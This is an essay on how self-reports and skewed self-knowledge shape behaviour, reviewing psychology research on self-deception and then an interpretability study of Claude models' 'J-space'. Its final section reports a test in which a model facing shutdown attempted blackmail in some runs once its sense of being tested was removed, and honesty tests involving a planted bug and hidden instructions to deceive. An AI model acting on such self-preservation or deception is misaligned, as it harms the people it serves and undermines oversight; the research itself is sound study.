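She prefers the Monet by 3 points overall. If she counts only what she can put into words, she prefers the cat by 3 points, even though every reason she gives is true. The features she left out will still affect her once the poster is on her wall. This would be feedback from a skewed sample, because the reasons she brought to mind changed what she did.

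Listing reasons could also make people's ratings less accurate even if the reasons aren't skewed. If thinking of good and bad points makes every jam seem about average, the ratings will be so close that chance outweighs the differences between them. But this doesn't easily explain the poster results, because one kind of poster became more popular and the other less.

These experiments were small, and a larger replication did not support Ap Dijksterhuis's related claim about complicated decisions. The effect of analysing reasons may also depend on what people know. Wilson and colleagues found in 1989 that it did not change the attitudes of people who knew a lot about the subject. But in 1999 Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine found that basketball fans predicted fewer winners correctly if they first analysed their reasons. That result is useful because predictions can be checked against the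 game results, without anyone having to judge what counts as good taste.

### A choice can change the weight of later evidence

Making a choice may also change how a person learns from what she sees next. In 2018 Bharath Chandra Talluri and colleagues showed people two clouds of moving dots, one after the other. After the first, people said which side of a reference line the dots were moving towards. After the second, they estimated the average direction of both clouds. The second cloud influenced their estimates more when its direction agreed with their choice than when it did not. A similar pattern appeared when people averaged numbers.

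A mathematical model in which the earlier choice changed how much weight people gave to new evidence fitted the data better than a model of a simpler bias, in which people shifted every estimate towards that choice by the same amount.

A bias like this could sustain a mistaken belief for a long time. Suppose the student has decided she is bad with people, and over a month she sees 20 equally strong pieces of evidence, half for the belief and half against. Together they should leave her opinion unchanged. But if she gives contrary evidence only 60 per cent of its proper weight, the month will count as 10 pieces for and 6 against, and she will become more certain with each month like it.

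Confidence seems to increase the bias. Max Rollwage and colleagues reported in 2020 that when people were very confident in a decision about moving dots, their brain activity tracked later evidence that supported the decision but hardly any that contradicted it. Confident people should need more contrary evidence to change their minds, but they should still give each piece its due weight. Rollwage and Stephen Fleming later used simulations to argue that some confirmation bias can help people whose confidence is a good guide to whether they are right, because it stops random noise from misleading them.

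The brain recordings compared decisions in which people happened to be more confident with decisions in which they were less confident, so a strong first impression could have caused both the confidence and the neglect of later evidence. It is also unclear whether the effect requires conscious access to the choice. Talluri and colleagues compare it to selective attention, which might follow from the decision even if the person were no longer thinking about it. Each decision also took only seconds, so the experiments don't show that people go on discounting evidence for weeks.

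### Training attention away from threats

Anxious people often seem to notice threats more than other people. If this skew makes them anxious, reducing it should help. In 2002 Colin MacLeod and colleagues published two experiments testing this, each with 64 students. A neutral word and a threatening one appeared together on a screen, then a small probe appeared where one of the words had been. Students had to identify the probe as fast as they could. The probe always replaced the neutral word for half the students, who gradually learned to look away from threats, and always replaced the threatening word for the other half.

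Afterwards, everyone tried to solve difficult anagrams under stress. The students who had learned to look away from threats became less upset than those who had learned to look towards them. This is one of the cleanest tests of feedback, because the researchers assigned the training at random and both groups saw the same kinds of words. But both words were clearly visible, so the training changed which word people attended to more than it changed which word they could have reported.

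Early trials with patients were encouraging. A meta-analysis of ten studies by Yuko Hakamata and colleagues (2010) found that the training reduced anxiety by about 0.6 standard deviations. Later results were much weaker. Per Carlbring and colleagues (2012) gave 79 people with social anxiety either the training or a sham version over the internet, and found no difference between the two groups. Ioana Cristea and colleagues (2015) combined 49 trials of this and related training, and found small effects and signs that researchers had published favourable results more often than unfavourable ones.

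In 2020 Liviu Fodor and colleagues published a network meta-analysis, which can compare several treatments even if no trial tested them all together. It included 65 trials on anxiety with about 3,900 people. In the main analysis, attention training did not reliably reduce anxiety more than sham training or a waiting list. Training people to interpret ambiguous situations less negatively reduced anxiety by about 0.3 standard deviations more than sham training. With that difference, a randomly chosen person from the trained group would be less anxious than one from the sham group about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the training did nothing. The results varied enough that a new trial might well find no benefit.

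If the training never changed what people attended to, we can learn little from its failure about whether a skewed sample causes anxiety. This may have happened often. When Anne-Wil Kruijt and colleagues pooled measurements from about 1,000 patients before training, they found no average bias towards threat on the probe task, so the training may have had little to correct. The task is also an unreliable measure of any one person's attention, so some patients may have had a bias that it missed.

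MacLeod and others have argued that anxiety did fall in the trials where training changed attention. This is consistent with attention affecting anxiety, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers can randomly assign people to training but not whether the training changes their attention. Trials in which attention changed may have differed in other ways, and people who became less anxious for some other reason may have paid less attention to threats as a result.

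The weak results therefore count against the claim that a brief preference for looking at threats is a major cause of most people's anxiety. They count less against the idea that the student's brooding distorts her view of herself, because learning to look away from a word within half a second is very different from ending hours of brooding over a conversation.

The benefits of a short course of training might also fade, as the effect of a run of good luck did in the earlier example of the student's expectations. But then patients should have been clearly less anxious just after training ended, when most trials measured them.

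## Self-deception as a test of whether a biased self-model pays

If people act on what they consciously believe about themselves, natural selection should favour accurate beliefs. Someone who overrates her strength will pick fights she loses. But people often overrate themselves. In one survey, 94 per cent of professors placed themselves in the top half of their profession. Either such mistakes do more good than harm, or they do little harm because conscious beliefs affect behaviour less than people think. Robert Trivers's theory of self-deception draws on both possibilities.

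Philosophers disagree about what self-deception is. On the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a self-deceived person holds a false belief despite evidence against it because of some motive or emotion, and may behave as if she partly knows the truth. A standard example is a man who thinks his wife is faithful although she stays out all night, but would conclude the opposite about anyone else's wife.

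### A front for other people

Trivers, an evolutionary biologist, first suggested his answer in 1976, in a foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, he accepts that a solitary animal would gain almost nothing by misinforming itself. But people live among others who try to catch them lying. A liar is often under stress, and listeners can look for signs of it in her eyes, voice and sweating palms. If she doesn't know that what she is saying is false, she will show none of these signs.

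He therefore proposes that people store true and false information at the same time, and that the truth tends to stay unconscious while the falsehood tends to be conscious. In his view, the conscious mind is partly a front for other people. If so, the conscious sample is skewed in a flattering direction because of its effect on them.

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add two more benefits. A sincere speaker avoids the mental effort of lying, and people punish an honest mistake less than a deliberate lie. They also don't require the truth to be stored somewhere in the mind. A person can deceive herself by never looking for unwelcome information, or by failing to remember it. This makes self-deception less paradoxical but potentially more harmful, because she can't act on the truth if no part of her mind holds it.

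### What the false belief costs

Van Leeuwen, in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception*, imagines an early human who is asked whether there is food by the river. There is, and he wants to keep it for himself. If he convinces himself there is none, he may be very persuasive, but he also won't go to the river to get the food.

Suppose there are 10 units of food. He gets half if he tells the truth, and nothing if he lies and the others don't believe him.

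| What he does | Chance that they believe him | Food he can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth and shares | – | 5 |
| Lies knowingly | 60% | 6 |
| Deceives himself, but goes to the river anyway | 90% | 9 |
| Deceives himself and stays away | 90% | 0 |

Self-deception is the best strategy if some unconscious process still takes the deceiver to the river, and the worst if his false belief keeps him at home. If the belief keeps him at home more than a third of the time, he would do better with an ordinary lie. Trivers's original theory therefore works best when conscious beliefs have little influence on the processes that control behaviour. Once those processes start learning from the flattering beliefs, the disadvantage of believing something false returns.

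The blogger Scott Alexander ran into this problem when he tried to turn the theory into a model of inner conflict. His *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010) compares the conscious mind, C, to a public relations agency. C controls what a person says, while the unconscious, U, controls nearly everything she does. He saw that the two can't be completely separate. Someone whose words never matched her actions would soon have no allies, so U must sometimes act on C's principles, for instance by giving money to a beggar.

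Alexander admitted that the model had a big gap in explaining "how and when U directly updates on C's information". His example is an airline passenger who sees a man holding a countdown timer and shouting slogans. The passenger needs language and conscious reasoning to understand the threat, but his heart still races. A reader called pjeby replied that there was no gap, because the unconscious responds to sense perceptions, including remembered or imagined ones. On that view, the passenger frightens himself by picturing an explosion.

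Neither of them offered data, but their exchange shows a difficulty with the theory. If imagined scenes can teach the unconscious about bombs, they can presumably also teach it about triumphs that never happened. For the theory to work, some mechanism would have to let warnings through and keep flattery out. A reader of another online essay, *Trivers on Self-Deception*, asked whether the theory implies that the unconscious doesn't believe the flattering lies, and whether anyone had tested this.

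The nearest thing to a test is an experiment by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, described by Trivers, in which people listened to recordings of voices and said which were their own. Sweating makes skin conduct electricity better, and this increase in conductance was larger when people heard themselves, even if they said the voice was someone else's. People who had been made to feel bad about themselves began to deny their own voices, so the errors seem to have been motivated. But Trivers also mentions evidence that other familiar voices produce a larger response than unfamiliar ones. The skin response may therefore have reflected only familiarity, without anything in the listener concluding that the voice was hers. The experiment also doesn't show that the hidden information could guide an action, as it seems to in those patients who deny their paralysis but approach tasks one-handed.

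Trivers offers himself as another example. He has a lifelong habit of pocketing pens, matches and chalk without noticing, and once took a school principal's keys off the desk between them. He had been finding the objects later for at least 40 years, but this had done little or nothing to make him aware of the habit as it happened. If he is right, his conscious knowledge had no effect on an unconscious routine. Conscious self-flattery would then not distort such a routine, but conscious knowledge would not correct it either. He reports that he even pockets his own chalk while lecturing and then has none to write with. Ordinary absent-mindedness could look much the same.

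### Objections to the theory

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks the theory leaves out consciousness itself. In *Deceiving ourselves about self-deception* (2011), he asks why unconscious robots would bother to misinform themselves in order to misinform others. This is a good objection if the theory is about experience, since the theory doesn't explain why the true or the false version of the facts should feel like anything. It has less force against a theory of access, because if others could detect a robot's lies, its designers might well keep the truth out of whatever controlled its speech.

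Robert Kurzban objects to the word "self-deception" because, if the mind consists of many specialised systems, there is no single self to deceive. He and Athena Aktipis propose that some of these systems manage what other people think of one's abilities and prospects. The claims these systems produce have to be plausible, but they need not be accurate or consistent with the information in other systems. Their account keeps most of Trivers's theory but changes its vocabulary. It also assumes that the flattering claims have little effect on the other systems, and that assumption needs testing.

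Van Leeuwen doubts that natural selection favoured self-deception. If it evolved to help people lie, they should deceive themselves mainly when a lie would be useful. But in his example, a nervous quarterback calms himself by believing that his coach won't be angry if he plays badly, and he may not want anyone else to believe it. People also often tell useful lies without believing them. And self-deceivers may not fool anyone else. In a 1999 study by Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross, students predicted the future of their own romantic relationships less accurately than their roommates and parents did.

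Van Leeuwen suggests that self-deception is a spandrel, a by-product of other features of the mind. People need to direct their attention for many reasons, and that ability may be enough to let a wish distort a belief. The quarterback, for example, dwells on the few signs that his coach is a nice man. These examples are good evidence that self-deception doesn't always serve lying. They don't rule out that it sometimes does, or that this was useful often enough to affect how it evolved.

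In 2009 Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett surveyed the kinds of false belief that evolution might have favoured for their own sake. They ruled out delusions, which result from a breakdown, and ordinary mistakes, which result from limited information. They also ruled out cases where a cautious policy would work as well as a false belief. For example, someone can jump back from every curved stick without believing that each one is a snake. That left only positive illusions, such as moderately inflated views of one's own abilities and future. Trivers also thinks these may help people directly, even without an audience. But *Living a Lie*, in Scientific American, points out that if the purpose of these illusions is motivation, people could simply have evolved to be more motivated while keeping an accurate view of themselves.

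### Convincing oneself first

*Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) tested the theory on 306 people who had to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man called Mark. Some would earn a bonus for making him seem likeable, some for making him seem unlikeable, and the rest for conveying whatever impression they formed. Before writing, everyone watched short videos of him and could stop after any of them. For some people the videos began well, with Mark returning a wallet, and ended with him punching a friend. Others saw the videos in reverse order.

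People paid to praise Mark stopped watching sooner if the good videos came first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. The opposite happened among people paid to criticise him. Soldà (2020) reports a similar sequence for beliefs about oneself. People who expected to have to persuade others overestimated their own performance more often, sought feedback in a way that made it more favourable, and were more persuasive as a result.

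The Mark experiment shows how a motive can skew a sample, but it is less clear that anyone deceived themselves. Zhang and Rand (2025) draw this distinction in their title, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*. Anybody who has seen only good videos of Mark will like him, just as people who stop trying something after a bad start end up thinking badly of it. The writers may have stopped watching because they had enough material. Those who stopped early also never saw the rest of the evidence, so they could not have unconsciously known the truth about Mark. At best, the result supports the 2011 version of the theory.

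Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, studied overconfidence. Their 288 participants spent ten minutes on an intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they would meet interviewers and could win 15 euros by convincing one interviewer that they had scored in the top two of their group. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and could win 3 euros in a bet designed to reward honest answers.

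Half of each group of four must be in the top two, so the average answer should have been 50 per cent. It was 57.8 per cent among people who didn't know about the interviews and 62.0 per cent among those who did. This difference was only just significant, but it was larger in a second experiment with 400 people, where the averages were 54.4 and 60.8 per cent. Expecting to have to impress someone seems to make people think slightly better of themselves.

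People might also have exaggerated in private because they were about to exaggerate in public. The bet did little to discourage this, since someone whose true chance was 50 per cent and who said 62 would lose only about 2 cents on average. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether a wish to appear consistent explained the result and found no sign that it did. They also found weak evidence that the effect was larger in people who thought confidence helps in interviews.

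To test whether confidence helps, the researchers showed each contestant a coloured ball. The ball had a 75 per cent chance of being black if the contestant was in the top two, and a 25 per cent chance otherwise, so its colour was evidence of their rank but also partly luck. Comparing contestants who had the same true result but saw different colours therefore shows the effect of the extra confidence. In the interview, each contestant said a single sentence stating the chance that they were in the top two. Interviewers rated a contestant's chances about 0.3 points higher for every percentage point of added confidence. Roughly half the effect seemed to come from the higher figures that confident contestants gave, and half from how they came across.

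The two results are weaker together than they look separately. Multiplying the 4 points of extra confidence by 0.3 gives an improvement of little more than 1 point in an interviewer's rating. In the second experiment, some contestants heard about the interview only after they had stated their beliefs, and they did just as well in it as those who had known beforehand. Their confidence had apparently risen to the same level by then. Most contestants also gave interviewers a higher figure than they privately believed, so self-deception had not replaced lying. The published version, *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), concludes that overconfidence is an adaptive technology with important social benefits. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from contestants saying one sentence to a stranger who could not check it and would never see them again.

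### Believing a score one cheated for

Flattering beliefs can also cost people money. In *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception*, Chance, Norton and colleagues (2011) gave some people a test with the answers printed on the page. Those people scored higher, and predicted that they would do about as well on a second test without the answers. They still overestimated their scores when inaccurate predictions lost them money.

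We would expect this if people learn about themselves from conscious evidence without correcting for where it came from. The score was in plain view, while the glances at the answers were easy to forget or explain away. If people kept any unconscious record of the cheating, it did not correct their predictions. But the mistake may not have come from a wish to think well of themselves. People who have seen an answer can easily feel that they knew it all along, and they could be wrong about this without any such motive. Chance and colleagues found that people expected to cheat in such a situation but did not expect to be fooled by their own cheating.

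*The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (2015) reports that the inflated predictions faded slowly, and only when people repeatedly faced evidence of their true ability. Even then, people were no less likely to deceive themselves the next time. The evidence from both papers needs independent confirmation, because Harvard concluded that Francesca Gino, a co-author of both, had committed misconduct in other research, which she denies. The 2015 paper is covered by Many Co-Authors, a project that asks Gino's collaborators who collected the data for each study.

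Peterson, DeYoung and colleagues (2003), in *Self-deception and failure to modulate responses despite accruing evidence of error*, used a card game to look for a disadvantage of self-deception. Players could make money only if they noticed signs that their approach was failing and changed it. Men strongly prone to self-deception were worse at this. The researchers measured that tendency rather than changing it, so some other trait, such as impulsiveness, could have caused both the self-deception and the losses.

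### When overconfidence wins

A false belief can pay even if it fools nobody else. In 2011 Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model in which two individuals each decide whether to claim a prize worth *r*. If only one claims it, she gets it for nothing. If both do, they fight, which costs each of them *c*, and the stronger one takes the prize. Neither is sure how strong the other is. Each claims the prize if she thinks she is stronger, that is, if

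*s* + *k* > *t*,

where *s* is her real strength, *t* is her estimate of her rival's, and *k* is her overconfidence. At *k* = 0 she sees herself accurately.

Let *q* be the chance that her rival also claims the prize, and *p* her chance of winning if they fight. On average, claiming is worth

(1 − *q*)*r* + *q*(*pr* − *c*),

and not claiming is worth nothing. Suppose she is probably the weaker of the two, so that *q* is 0.7 and *p* is 0.3. If the prize is worth 10 and a fight costs 4, claiming is worth 2.3 on average. An accurate person would think herself weaker and walk away with nothing. An overconfident one would claim the prize and lose most of her fights, but do better overall because her rival backs down 30 per cent of the time.

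In the model, overconfidence beats accuracy only if the prize is large enough compared with the cost of fighting and people are unsure of each other's strength. If a fight costs 10 instead of 4, the same claim loses 1.9 on average, and underconfidence can do better than accuracy. If everyone could see who was stronger, a stronger rival would always claim the prize too, and the weaker person who claimed it would always lose.

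The model assumes that people claim a prize only when they think they are stronger. That is a poor rule when prizes are valuable, and overconfidence makes up for it. Someone with an accurate view of herself could do at least as well by claiming whenever the expected payoff was positive. By McKay and Dennett's standard, the false belief would then be unnecessary, unless the belief was easier for evolution to change than the rule.

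Overconfidence helps in this model only because people act on it. In Trivers's original theory, a false belief works best when it affects what people say without changing the rest of their behaviour. The same inflated belief could therefore be useful for opposite reasons, and we can't tell which one applies just by finding that people are overconfident. We could learn more by raising people's confidence at random, as in the experiment with coloured balls, and then observing how they behave when they have nobody to impress.

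### Good for whom

Like a habit of brooding, overconfidence could have helped people leave descendants without doing them any good. If it made men take risks that shortened their lives but brought them more children, natural selection could favour it. These experiments measured accuracy and small gains or losses to the person over an hour or so, not effects on how many descendants people leave.

Some longer-term evidence comes from a study that followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years, according to Scientific American. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but overrating their intelligence showed no such link. Neither kind of overconfidence predicted better mental health or performance. These results fit a social benefit better than a private one, though the link with popularity is only a correlation.

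The student's belief that she is bad with people is harder to explain this way because it is unflattering. Trivers discusses one unflattering self-image, in a woman whose mother had abused her. Her therapist speculated that, as a child, she had come to see her mother as good and herself as bad because this let her stay devoted to her mother and so receive some care. At thirty she still thought badly of herself. Even if this belief had once helped her, it no longer protected her from anything and had become a burden.

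Trivers thinks self-deception can do enormous harm. He and Huey Newton analysed the cockpit recording of Air Florida Flight 90, which crashed just after take-off in 1982. The co-pilot had pointed out the snow on the wings, and during take-off he kept mentioning that the instrument readings looked wrong. The pilot spoke once in that time, to explain the readings away. Trivers suggests that overconfidence may have served the pilot well in many less dangerous situations. He accepts that such evidence is only suggestive, because people study disasters after the fact. Such studies leave out flights on which an overconfident pilot landed safely.

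## Changing the accessible contents of AI models

Psychologists can convince someone that she chose a different photograph, but they can't replace one thought in her mind and leave everything else as it was. Researchers can come much closer to this with a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They can read the numbers inside the model, change a few of them partway through its processing, and compare its answer with the one it gives to the same text without the change. Any difference between the two answers was caused by the change.

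These experiments study something that works like conscious access, but they don't show whether the model experiences anything. In the main study of this kind, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) take no position on that question. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they studied.

### Finding what a model is ready to put into words

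A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer reads the activation and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, *W*, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

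Gurnee and colleagues looked for the parts of earlier activations that a model is ready to put into words, even if it is about to write something else. Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They take the activation *h* at one layer and one position in the text, and calculate how a tiny change in it would alter the final activations at that position and every later one. They then average the result over many positions and 1,000 passages:

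*J* = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Multiplying an activation by *J*, rescaling the result, and then multiplying by *W* gives a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such an activation tends to make the model write, now or later.

Averaging over many passages separates a model's general tendency to write a word from how it uses an idea in one passage. In a question about how many legs an animal has, for example, the idea of a spider makes the answer "8" more likely. Over a thousand unrelated passages, that effect should mostly disappear, leaving the tendency to write "spider".

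Each token therefore has its own direction in the space of possible activations. The J-space is the set of activations one can build by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It isn't a separate group of artificial neurons, and it never accounts for more than about 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations. Its contents make sense only in the layers between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the model.

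In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. It copied the sentence correctly. Meanwhile, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although the model wrote neither.

### Exchanging one concept for another

Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts. If *V* holds the two directions, *c* the original amounts and *c*′ the exchanged ones, the new activation is

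*h*′ = *h* + *V*(*c*′ − *c*).

If the activation contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" before the swap, it contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" afterward. Everything at right angles to both the "spider" and "ant" directions stays the same. After the swap, the model answered "6".

Replacing "spider" with "ant" may also slightly change the readings for other animals, because the directions for different words overlap. This replacement is still far more precise than asking a person to imagine something or passing an electric current through their skull.

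To test whether the J-space has a special role, Gurnee and colleagues obtained a model's representation of each concept by another method, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. In the other, it had to answer 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider. The table shows how often the answer changed to the concept the researchers had put in. They counted a naming trial as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and a reasoning trial only if the new answer was the most likely one.

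| What the researchers exchanged | Naming | Two-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the relevant J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the concepts' variance in the naming test, and about 10 to 15 per cent in the reasoning test. The last row suggests that even the effect of the part outside the J-space comes mostly from later layers copying the new concept into the J-space.

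The naming result partly follows from the method, because the researchers built the lens from effects on what the model writes. The reasoning result is more informative, because the model never has to write "spider". Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the idea of a spider before it has worked out the number. This makes it less likely that the effect comes from the "spider" direction also containing a little of the answer "8".

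A single exchange can also affect several processes. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, however, such exchanges succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 with countries and none of the 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may identify the wrong location for them.

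Replacing a planned rhyme even changed the words before it. The model was going to end a line with "coming fight", but when the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light". This is good evidence that J-space contents affect later processing, much of which happens outside the J-space. But the effects last only as long as the text does, and the model learned nothing from any of these replacements.

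### Tasks that ignore the exchange

In one of the best tests, changing an accessible content did not change routine processing, which leaves the claim about feedback weaker than it would otherwise be. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. While the model read a question about the passage, they replaced the language's name in the model's accessible contents with the name of another language. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

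The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about as often in every task, so being accessible didn't make it useful to every process. The model could still read the Spanish passage, which may be why it could continue the text without the label.

The second test used 11 passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a passage, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. Number words entered the J-space when the researchers asked for the count or for its first letter, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65 in one case. When the model only had to continue the text, the number words were absent, and trying to swap them didn't change where it broke the line. Their absence is more informative than the failed swap, since swapping words that aren't there should have little effect.

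The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, over narrower or wider bands of layers. They left in the directions for words the model was already likely to write next. Across 14 tasks, even the heaviest removal had almost no effect on how well the model answered multiple-choice questions, judged whether a review was positive, spotted the odd one out, found an answer in a passage or judged grammar. Performance fell almost to zero on two-step reasoning, and well below the level of Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia questions, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

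Most of the tasks on which performance held up have short answers or a few options, while many of those on which it fell require the model to write text, where small errors could accumulate. But that can't be the whole explanation, because performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down the steps means the model doesn't have to hold them in the J-space.

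They describe the tasks that survive removal of the J-space as automatic, but admit that they can't predict which tasks will need it. If "automatic" just means "survives the removal", the result can't be evidence that automatic tasks don't need a workspace. Independent tests of automaticity would help. In one such test, the model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, and had to name either that country or a different one. With "France" removed from the earlier J-space layers, the model could still name France when asked to, but it also named France about five times as often when it was supposed to name a different country. This resembles a person who can give a habitual answer but can't hold it back.

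Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote a commentary on the work after exchanges with the Anthropic team, proposed another test based on trace conditioning, in which people have to connect two events across a gap. In the model's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space contents made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

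Removing J-space contents also made the larger models describe their own processing in more detached, mechanical language, but control changes of the same size did not. The removal had the same effect when the models described someone opening a letter from an old friend, so the J-space seems to help a model write about experience in general. A model's rich descriptions of its own experience therefore aren't good evidence that it has any.

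### Which contents get in

Researchers can roughly compare what is accessible in a language model with everything the model represents, which nobody can yet do for a person's thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features. After they set aside features that mainly prompt the next word, at most about 15 per cent were closely aligned with the J-space. Many of those least aligned with it concerned grammar and bookkeeping, such as headings in academic papers.

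The J-space is therefore a skewed sample of what the model represents, with too many concepts that have names and too few technical details. But some of the skew must come from the lens, which has one direction for each token and so can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write, even if the model could report it.

The model's task also affects what enters the J-space. When the researchers asked what part of speech would come next in a passage, the word "adjective" appeared there, but it did not when the model just had to predict the next word, which was an adjective. This skew is probably helpful, since the model needs the grammatical label only for the first task.

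Training a model to be an assistant can apparently also change which aspects of a message become accessible to it. The researchers compared an assistant with the base model Anthropic had made it from. Both read a message from someone who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and no longer felt pain. While the models were still reading, the assistant's J-space contained "unsafe" and "dangerous", whereas the base model's contained words like "pain".

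Accessible information about a model's own situation can affect its behaviour. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and it called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 71 per cent of them. After the researchers removed "fake", "fictional" and similar words from the J-space, it called the scenario a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most runs it still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail was wrong. The researchers compared these results only with those from the unaltered model. They did not try removing an equal number of unrelated words, which would have shown whether the change came from losing the suspicion of a test or from more general disruption.

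### Training a model on what it would say

Exchanging concepts shows the immediate effects of an accessible content. To test something closer to feedback from self-report, Gurnee and colleagues changed what a model would say about a situation if asked, then measured its behavior without asking.

The researchers had Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks and interrupted each one at a random point to ask a question, such as which principles the model should be considering. To get the answers, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the company wants Claude to behave, and had it write a few paragraphs applying them to the task. They then trained the model to give these answers without seeing the principles. They trained it only on its answers, not on its work in the tasks.

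The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In each of the first test's 27 cases, it took over from an agent that had looked for software bugs, found none and planted one. It then had to summarise the progress so far. The second test used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, for instance by exaggerating a client's legal risks to justify higher fees. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (openly honest) to 1 (fully deceptive).

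After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model had written anything. The researchers removed 176 of these words for the first test and 63 for the second, from both the original and trained models.

| | Original model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Planted bugs, words removed | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
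| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Hidden instructions, words removed | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

In the first test, nearly all the benefit of training depended on the removed concepts. In the second, most of the benefit may have come from something else, such as concepts missing from the researchers' list. Removing the words raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23, an increase equal to more than half the improvement from training, but it also made the original model more deceptive. With the words removed from both models, the trained model still scored 0.25 lower, about three quarters of the original difference.

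Several controls are missing. The researchers could have trained another copy of the model on equally long reflections about something neutral, such as tidy code. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) makes this control more important because it claims that models can become better agents by training on their own explanations of past attempts. Some of the benefit might therefore come from reflecting on a task at all. A second control could use essays that apply the same principles to what other people should do, to test whether it matters that the model was describing its own situation. A third could remove 176 unrelated words from the trained model, to check whether its new habits were just easier to disrupt.

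The reflections also came close to describing the right behaviour. In one training example, the model had silenced a failing test, and the reflection described this as deceptive. Such text makes it fairly clear what an honest progress report would contain, though it doesn't give an example of one.

Even with these controls, the experiment would differ from the student telling herself that she is bad with people and then acting on it. The trained model wrote no reflection during the tests, so no self-report could have affected its answers. Training changed how readily the model would make certain reports, which changed its behaviour because reporting and acting use some of the same representations. It was also the researchers who chose the reflections and adjusted the model's connections.

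All the reflections in this experiment pushed the model towards honesty. Researchers could test whether a skewed self-model worsens a system's decisions by taking two copies that had done equally well in the past, and training one on accurate reflections about its work and the other on reflections that mention only its failures. They could then check whether the second copy becomes too cautious on tasks it can do.

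### How far the comparison with a brain goes

Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a landmark in research on consciousness. They aren't neutral, since the work supports a theory they helped develop, and Dehaene acknowledges using Claude to help write the first draft of their commentary. But they describe important differences between the J-space and the human workspace.

Ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated in AI models. Dehaene and Naccache suggested looking for an abrupt switch, and proposed a test with images of increasing contrast to show whether the J-space switches on suddenly while activity in earlier layers rises smoothly. At their suggestion, the Anthropic team looked for such a switch by feeding a model mixtures of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the mixture.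 From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, it was close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. However, the rest of the activation also switched, only slightly later than the J-space part.

The J-space's capacity is also hard to compare with a person's. About 25 directions are usually active at once, but many belong to the same idea. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any layer.

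For feedback, the most important difference between a language model and the brain is that the model has no recurrent loop within a single pass through its layers. A concept that enters the J-space in a middle layer can affect only later layers, both for the current word and for the words that follow. It can't reach the earliest layers unless the model outputs text and then takes it as input.

Dehaene and Naccache also point out that a conversation doesn't change the model's long-term connections. Unless someone trains it further, the model can adapt to a situation only by using the text in its context window.

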